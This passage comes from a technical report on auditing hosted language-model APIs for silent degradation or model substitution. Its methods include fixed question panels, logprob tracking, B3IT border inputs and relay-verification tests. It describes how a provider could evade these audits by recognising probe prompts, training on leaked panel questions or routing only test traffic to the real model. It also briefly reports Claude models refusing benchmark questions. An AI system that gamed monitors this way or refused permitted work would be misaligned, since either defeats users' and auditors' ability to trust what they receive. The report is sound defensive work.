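|---|---|---|---|
| September 24 – October 3 | 58.4% | – | 588 |
| October 4–13 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| October 14–23 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change met the threshold that the project had registered in advance. (The −1.5 is slightly more than the difference between the two published scores, possibly because the comparison handles missing answers differently.)

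The standard error is small because every window uses the same questions. If LiveNerf asks each question once a day, a window contains 780 answers, and a standard error of 1.8 points implies a variance of about 0.126 when the model repeats a question. The total variance at 58.4% accuracy is 0.584 × 0.416, or 0.243. The other 0.117 comes from differences between questions, which cancel when the questions stay the same. With 78 new questions of the same kind in each window, each asked ten times, the standard error of the change would have been

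√(2 × (0.117/78 + 0.126/780)) = 5.8 points

NinjaHawk puts the minimum detectable effect at about 6.6 points per window. The usual formula gives 5.0 points (2.8 × 1.8), but it assumes 95% confidence and LiveNerf requires 99%. If true accuracy on the panel had fallen by three points, a single window would have had only about a one-in-six chance of crossing the significance threshold.

The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest decline, because the 95% confidence interval for the last window runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 2.0. An auditor who wants to claim that a model is stable should choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. This interval would support the claim that accuracy on the panel fell by no more than six points, but not the claim that it fell by no more than three.

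A 6.6-point drop on the panel is about five questions, or 0.2% of the original pool, so the panel can detect losses that would hardly affect an ordinary benchmark score. But it covers only questions that were already uncertain. Opus 5.5 got about 2,100 of the original questions right every time. If it began to fail 1% of those, its score on the full pool would drop by 0.9 points, but its panel score would not change.

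NinjaHawk does not claim that users who report problems are imagining them. The panel has no long conversations or coding projects, so it would have missed a fault like the one in March 2026 that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning after an idle hour. The project planned to run for 30 days but has extended the series to 45, which takes it to November 7.

### Less reasoning and an older model

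For the positive controls, LiveNerf lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium and then to low. In a separate test, it replaced Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy, with standard error | Change divided by its error | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | 1.1 | −26% |
| Low effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | 1.8 | −62% |
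| Opus 5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | 0.6 | about −23% |

At 99% confidence, a change has to be at least about 2.6 times its standard error to be statistically significant. Accuracy fell in all three controls, as expected, but none of the drops came close to that threshold, even when the change removed most of the model's output. The controls therefore did not show that accuracy can reveal a known change.

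The large errors suggest that the controls used far fewer answers than a ten-day window. If low effort lowers the score by 8.3 points, a full window would almost certainly detect it. It would detect a 4.2-point loss from medium effort just over a third of the time, and a 3.8-point loss from the model swap about 30% of the time. Detecting the swap reliably would take windows of about 30 days. All these figures depend on uncertain estimates. For example, the true effect of low effort could plausibly be anything from nothing to 17 points. NinjaHawk rightly concludes that a test that cannot reliably detect a swap between two related models is no evidence that a swap has not happened.

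The result for the swap is weak even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, which the panel covers. The screening may explain this. LiveNerf discarded every question that Opus 5.5 always got right, including any that Opus 5 would fail. If Opus 5 failed 2% of those 2,100 questions, the screening would have removed 42 questions that clearly separate the two models.

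An auditor who is mainly worried about substitution should screen questions with both models and keep those that the new model always gets right and the old one often gets wrong. With 20 questions that Opus 5.5 always answered correctly and Opus 5 answered correctly half the time, replacing Opus 5.5 entirely with Opus 5 would produce about ten failures on the first day. The auditor would have to confirm those rates with new answers from both models, because questions selected for a large gap tend to show a smaller one when asked again, through regression to the mean.

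A bigger panel would also help. Toloka, a data company, tested successive OpenAI models on 711 fixed office-workflow tasks. In two comparisons at matched effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 and 4.0 points below GPT-5.5, and both differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0016). LiveNerf measured a gap of about the same size between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### What token counts add

Output length changed much more clearly than accuracy in the effort tests. One reason is that reasoning effort directly affects how much a model writes, while its effect on the final answer is indirect. Another is that a right-or-wrong mark records very little about each answer. Suppose that the length of repeated answers to one question typically varies by 40% (an invented figure). The difference in average length between two runs of the panel would then have a standard error of

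0.4 × √(2/78) = 0.064, or 6.4%

A 26% fall is four times that error, so one day's run could reveal a switch to medium effort. If the switch truly lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, detecting it reliably from accuracy would take windows of about 25 days.

LiveNerf's median answer length was 3% above the baseline in the second window and 1% above it in the third. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not move all of these requests to medium effort for a long period, but weaker evidence against a change that affects few requests. If 5% of requests received low effort, the average length would fall by about 3% and the median would probably move less. An auditor should record the length of every answer and look for an unusual number of short ones.

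A change in length does not show whether answers have become better or worse. In a small coding test by Latitude, failed runs at maximum effort used a median of 10,535 tokens, compared with 8,282 for successful ones. The direction of a change can also depend on the task. Franzen reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 finishes typical work with fewer tokens than Opus 5, but Opus 5 used fewer on LiveNerf's questions. An auditor therefore needs a baseline for length, as well as accuracy, on the same questions.

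Token counts can change for reasons unrelated to effort. SemiAnalysis notes that Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, so the same text could produce a different count. The model also hid its reasoning by default, though the provider still charged for it. An auditor could avoid the tokenizer problem by counting the characters in the visible answer, but would have only the provider's own figure for the hidden reasoning.

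Refusals can look like reduced effort, because a short refusal lowers both accuracy and length. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when refusals counted as failures. When the testing company Vals AI sent the refused questions to an older Claude model, the combined score was 93.18%. Refusal rates may also change after release. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that it had launched the model with an extra-wide safety margin against misuse in cyberattacks and was working to reduce false positives. An auditor should count refusals separately from wrong answers and record which model replied, if the service reports it.

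Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that a seller can set the quality of a hosted model through a control that buyers cannot observe. Reasoning effort is one such control, and buyers can estimate it indirectly from token counts. Token counts may reveal nothing about other controls, such as storing the model's weights at lower precision, which could reduce accuracy without changing the length of its answers.

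### Freezing a panel with bad questions in it

LiveNerf's reviewers examined 80 questions, including two that the project later excluded. They found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. The screening probably favored ambiguous questions because it selected those with mixed results, and a model may read an ambiguous question one way on some attempts and another way on the rest. LiveNerf could not tell a hard question from a badly written one because it screened with only one model, whereas Fluid Benchmarking had answers from 102.

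NinjaHawk kept the panel as it was, documented the faults and added a sensitivity analysis to check their effect. This was sensible because a wrong answer key is wrong in every window, so it cannot make an unchanged model appear to change. Removing questions after seeing the results would also let the project choose, even unintentionally, the set that gave the result it preferred. Ambiguous questions can still reveal a change if the model's answers begin to reflect a different reading.

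The case against freezing is that bad questions can hide a decline. Suppose that 42 of the 80 questions are sound, that the 30 ambiguous ones do not respond to ability at all, and that a weaker model agrees with the eight wrong keys more often. This is a pessimistic assumption. If the model's accuracy fell by ten points on the sound questions and its agreement with the wrong keys rose by ten, the panel's score would change by

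(42 × (−10) + 8 × 10)/80 = −4.25 points

That is well below the 6.6 points LiveNerf can detect. Accuracy on the sound questions would have to fall by more than 15 points before the panel reliably showed it. A panel of only the 42 sound questions would be better at detecting a decline despite having more random error, because its minimum detectable effect would be about nine points.

An auditor can remove bad questions without biasing the result by having reviewers who have not seen the daily scores choose which to drop, then recalculating the baseline and every later window from the stored answers. LiveNerf publishes its raw logs, so outsiders could do this too. Reviewing the questions before the baseline begins would be better still. At the 15 minutes per question and $40 an hour assumed earlier, checking 80 questions would cost $800. That is probably several times the cost of running the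 panel for 45 days, but the auditor would pay it only once.

### Public questions and a model compared with itself

All of LiveNerf's questions come from public sources, so Opus 5.5 may have seen many of them in training. This would be a serious problem for comparing it with another company's model, but the effect of any exposure before release mostly cancels out when Opus 5.5 is compared with itself. The screening also removes questions that the model has memorized completely, because it always answers them correctly. Questions that it remembers only partly can still get through, and scores on them may be slow to fall if the model gets worse.

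An auditor can use the positive controls to find such questions. If the model gives the same answers to a question at low effort as at high effort, the question probably does not require much reasoning, either because the model remembers the answer or because the question is simple. The auditor would need many answers per question to see this, and then new answers to confirm it.

Contamination could hide a decline if Anthropic updated the model's weights after further training on the panel's questions. Let d be the true fall in accuracy, s the baseline score and m the share of questions that the model has newly memorized. If it always matches the key on those questions, then

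measured change = m × (1 − s) − (1 − m) × d

With LiveNerf's baseline of 58.4%, an m of 0.137, or about 11 of the 78 questions, would completely hide a true fall of 6.6 points. The risk is small while the weights stay the same and grows with every update, announced or not.

Publishing the panel adds to that risk even though the questions were already public, because it identifies the 78 used in the audit. A company could train on them, or recognize them when they arrive each day and have the model reason longer on them. There is no sign that Anthropic has done either. To check, an auditor could keep a second panel private, made of newly written questions screened the same way, and run it less often. If scores on the public panel held steady while scores on the private one fell, memorization or special treatment would be a likely explanation.

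The eight wrong keys could also help detect memorization, as wrong keys did for Land and Bikel. LiveNerf collects about 80 answers to those eight questions over ten days. If agreement with the wrong keys rose suddenly while the total score held steady or rose, that would be a reason to stop trusting the panel.

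## Logprob tracking and B3IT: detecting a changed model from single tokens

With each token, some services return its logprob, the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the logprobs of the most likely alternatives. These numbers can reveal much smaller changes than LiveNerf's accuracy score could. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect changes with a one-letter prompt and a one-token reply. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

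Logprob tracking tests only whether the model's probabilities have changed; it does not measure ability. A follow-up method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), checks for such changes in services that return only text.

### How logprob tracking works

The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The service returns the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, depending on the provider. The auditor sends this request N times, then another N times later to see whether anything has changed.

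For each token i, let aᵢ be its average logprob in the earlier batch and bᵢ its average in the later one. If n different tokens appear across the two batches, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

When a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor fills in the lowest logprob on that list, since the missing value cannot be higher.

A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. The auditor pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, and recalculates S. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original.

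Here is an invented example with four responses a week and only two tokens:

| Response | "Hello", last week | "The", last week | "Hello", this week | "The", this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.56 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.55 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −1.21 | −0.58 | −1.09 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −1.19 | −0.57 | −1.11 |
| Average | −0.505 | −1.195 | −0.565 | −1.105 |

The averages differ by 0.06 and 0.09, so S is 0.075. There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S of 0.075, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

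In this example, the probability of "Hello" fell from 60.4% to 56.8%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,000 answers from each week to detect this drop reliably.

An exact comparison of logprobs would not work, because identical requests return slightly different values. The variation comes from the hardware and software. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Rounding makes the result depend slightly on that order. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The randomness in how a model picks its next token plays no part, because the server calculates the logprobs before it picks. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, the logprobs fluctuated around their averages.

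### The TinyChange experiment

To find out how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. Some variants were trained further on 1 to 512 real conversations. Others had random noise added to their weights, or a fraction of their weights removed. The researchers mixed their test prompts with other requests to imitate the varying load on a real server.

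They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One was Model Equality Testing, which *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced to check which model an API is serving. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from two endpoints and compares the texts position by position. If k(x, y) is the similarity of two texts, the distance between endpoints P and Q is

MMD² = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

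This "maximum mean discrepancy" is close to zero if answers from different endpoints resemble each other as much as answers from the same endpoint. The comparison used 25 prompts with 50-token answers.

The other method compared accuracy question by question on 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

The results are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a test of a changed model gives a larger statistic than a test of the unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

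| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 MMLU questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The yearly costs follow from the token counts. Each test pools 20 samples, ten from each period, but an hourly auditor collects only one new sample an hour and reuses the earlier ones. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the paper's prices were $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so

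cost per year = (3 × input + 12 × output)/1,000,000 × 8,760/20

For logprob tracking, this is $0.000324 × 438, or $0.14. The rounded token counts give $143 for Model Equality Testing and $328 for the MMLU questions, close to the published figures.

Logprob tracking's main advantage over the MMLU questions is cost, since the two AUC intervals overlap. But it was clearly better at finding the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers deleted about one weight in a thousand, while the MMLU test needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. Logprob tracking usually detected even a single step of ordinary extra training.

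None of the methods detected LoRA fine-tuning well. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step.

The choice of prompt hardly mattered. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the prompt "x", probably because most modifications alter weights throughout the model and so affect its response to almost any prompt.

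The low cost matters because earlier monitoring projects were hard to sustain. DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a reduced benchmark and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) avoided benchmarks by comparing features such as sentiment and vocabulary, but it used 2,000 fictional reviews generated by each OpenAI model.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

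Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this many hourly tests would produce about 227 false alarms a day even if nothing changed.

They used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above was only 0.075, so this rule would not have reported it. The live monitoring was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory tests, and probably missed many small changes.

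It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The full data covered 42.8 endpoint-years, so the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero across the 19 endpoints tracked at OpenAI. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower.

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. A hosting company can change what it serves even though the published weights do not change.

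The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 37 were real or what caused them, but most of the shifts were probably too large to be random error.

### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

Logprob tracking works only where the provider returns logprobs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT, which needs only the first token of each reply.

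B3IT depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The model gives every possible token a raw score z, and at temperature T the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being sampled, and their scores differ by g. At temperature T, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). If the scores are tied, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature.

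Suppose an update to the model creates a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need more than 600,000 answers from before and after the update to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995%. Six answers would then almost certainly be identical, which would happen only 3% of the time if the tokens were still tied.

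A prompt that produces such a tie is called a border input. The paper's phase-transition theorem shows that ties make a test extremely sensitive at low temperatures, while other prompts become useless. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the effect of a small change in the weights with the randomness of the model's choices:

SNR² = (1/T²) × hᵀJᵀΣJh

Here h is the direction in which the weights moved, J describes how the token scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes the randomness of the choice between tokens. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest score. As T approaches 0,

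- SNR² → 0 if k = 1
- SNR² → ∞ if k ≥ 2, for almost every direction h

The reason is easiest to see with two tokens. If p is the probability of one token and d is how quickly the gap between their scores changes as the weights move, the formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p)d²/T²

With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ while T² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, p(1 − p) is roughly exp(−g/T) at low temperatures, which shrinks much faster than T². The model then gives the same answer every time, and a small change in the weights does not alter it.

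Exact ties are common enough in practice to use, although they should almost never occur if the scores can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute their frequency to rounding, which can make nearly equal scores identical, and to small variations between identical requests.

### Finding border inputs and testing them

To find border inputs, the auditor sends each of thousands of very short prompts three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts produce both 75% of the time. The researchers calculated that a fourth attempt would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs.

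The auditor then picks five border inputs and samples each 50 times as a baseline. Each later check takes three new samples per input, or 15 tokens. For each input, the auditor calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the baseline was split 50:50 between two tokens and all three new samples return the same one, the distance is 0.5.

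Using only one input would give too many false alarms, because three answers from an unchanged 50:50 tie are all the same 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on five such inputs at once is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. Averaging the distance over five inputs therefore makes false alarms much rarer, although with hourly checks of an unchanged model, the average would still reach 0.5 about nine times a year.

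B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an expanded set of TinyChange variants made from nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 at zero temperature, better than in the earlier study, but cost $67 a year. At about the same cost as B3IT, it reached only 0.61.

### Results on live services

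Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. A few of these endpoints required the model to write some reasoning before it answered, which made each check more expensive. The search could not work on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

Even for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the search found 19 border inputs on Google's Vertex AI and none on Google AI Studio. Many endpoints also behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls this a mystery. He says providers may have special rules for zero, but he would not expect those rules to produce such a jump.

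The sample left out endpoints that cost more than an average of $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes most flagship models. The 78% figure may not apply to those models, especially if customers cannot see their reasoning or set the temperature.

In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule, equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is almost three times the rate found with logprob tracking, but the endpoints and the rules were different.

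One of the eight changes has a clear explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The company listed this in its public changelog, but a customer who did not read it could have kept using the old name without knowing the model had changed. Two more changes, at other companies, may reflect a similar replacement of an older DeepSeek model.

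Hourly monitoring of these endpoints would have cost an average of $0.52 a year each, and finding the border inputs and recording the baseline cost less than half a cent. Auditors have to repeat the setup after a change, because the update that triggers the alarm usually breaks the ties. Border inputs also do not carry over between models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint and accumulates evidence over time, much as the betting test of Richter and colleagues does.

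### Checking a reseller against the original

Logprob tracking and B3IT compare an endpoint with its own past, so they cannot show that a service has run the wrong model from the start. For example, a reseller, or relay, might advertise an expensive model but always send requests to a cheaper one. Detecting this requires comparing the endpoint with a trusted reference, such as the developer's own API.

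If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run the reference copy locally. *DiFR* (2025) outlines one method for this case, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among those 100. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

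Two methods from 2026 need only text from both services. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. *KBF* uses facts between these extremes, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, on which a model gives the same answer every time but other models often differ. The reference model's answer can be wrong, as long as it is consistent.

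The auditor first reruns the chosen questions on the reference model to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed about three of its 224 answers. Allowing for uncertainty, the true rate of change could be as high as 4.4%. If the reseller's answers differed from the reference answers at that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur less than 5% of the time, so the auditor raises an alarm at 16.

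Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites even when the prompt asks for a random choice. The auditor sends each of five prompts 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to compare the choices with 1,000 stored answers from the reference. This gives five p-values, which the auditor combines using

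T = (1/5) × Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

One prompt with a very small p-value is enough to raise an alarm. For example, if four prompts give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, then T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005.

| | Knowledge-boundary questions | Relay test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 105–681 questions, in batches of ten | 250 short requests |
| Cost of one audit | up to $0.67 (GPT-6 Astra) | $0.003–0.048 |
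| Cost of the reference | $0.31–2.17 for each of six flagship models | $0.06–0.96 for each of four models |
| Substitutions tested | detected all 155 | 240 pairs, with strong average evidence against nearly all |
| Same model with altered prompts or settings | no false alarms in 30 trials | frequent alarms |

The last row shows the most important difference. Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and background documents for five unchanged models. Their test raised no alarms, while Model Equality Testing raised 29 in 30 trials. Miao and colleagues found that instructions such as asking for direct answers or a particular format led to alarms in at least 99% of audits of an unchanged DeepSeek model. Larger alterations, such as adding a persona or a long irrelevant text, led to alarms in every audit of GPT-6 Sol.

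Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the auditor wants to detect. A customer who suspects a reseller of swapping models would not want to accuse the reseller because of a harmless system prompt. But a user of Grok might want to know that somebody had altered its prompt.

Because it tolerates small differences, Fang and colleagues' method flagged none of nine services that ran quantized versions of the reference models. A more sensitive comparison of individual answers separated four of the nine from the reference. The main test also missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the replacement was more expensive than the advertised model, since a stronger model often gives the same factual answers.

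Resellers can also swap models for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues detected this 95% of the time once a cheap substitute handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes of similar quality had to handle between 22% and 55%.

In a test of real resellers on six platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, six of which were supposed to be Claude models. On one platform, "Claude Opus 4.6" gave a different answer from the reference on 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% when the real model was tested against itself. Chance could explain one or two of the seven failures, but not a gap that large. The method still cannot prove which model the endpoint was running.

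The same questions can reveal changes over time. All 16 reference models still matched their stored answers after seven weeks. After about six months, 10 of the 11 retested models still matched, but GLM-5's disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

### Why leaked prompts matter less

Unlike a benchmark question, the prompt "x" has no right answer for a model to learn. Training a model on that prompt would probably change its probabilities and trigger the auditor's alarm. The same is true of border inputs. Even the factual questions of Fang and colleagues measure agreement with a reference, so a substitute that has learned the true boiling points would still fail on the questions that the reference gets wrong.

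These tests cannot become too easy either, because they have no maximum score for better models to reach. An auditor who thinks a provider has recognized the prompt "x" can easily switch to another, although the new one needs its own baseline before it can reveal a change.

A leak still helps a provider that wants to deceive the auditor, because the provider could recognize the leaked prompts and send them to the original model, and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

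### Interpreting an alarm

An alarm shows that the output probabilities have changed, but not whether the model has become better, worse or less safe. One extra training step can trigger the detector without making a difference users would notice. S measures how far the probabilities moved on one meaningless prompt, so a larger S does not necessarily mean more harm. A change that weakened the model's refusals could produce the same S as one that improved its arithmetic.

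Harmless maintenance can also set off an alarm. New processors, updated software or a different way of grouping requests may shift the logprobs slightly and permanently. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens at the provider Chutes changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. They argue that providers should disclose even infrastructure changes, since any systematic difference can affect research that depends on the model. An alarm gives an auditor reason to investigate further, perhaps with a panel that measures ability.

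The service users receive can change without triggering an alarm. A provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token. Rare faults are also easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 24 independent samples would have had an 82% chance of containing no misrouted request.

Evasion is harder to rule out, because a one-letter prompt with a one-token reply looks nothing like ordinary use, and a provider could easily recognize it and return stored logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a provider's reputation from being caught would outweigh the benefit. Providers can also block the requests without meaning to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

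An auditor can afford to make the requests look more normal. At the prices used above, hourly requests with 16 output tokens would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14, or about $2.55 with a 33-token prompt as well. The auditor could then rotate through many ordinary-looking prompts, each with its own baseline, although the request for logprobs might still reveal the test.
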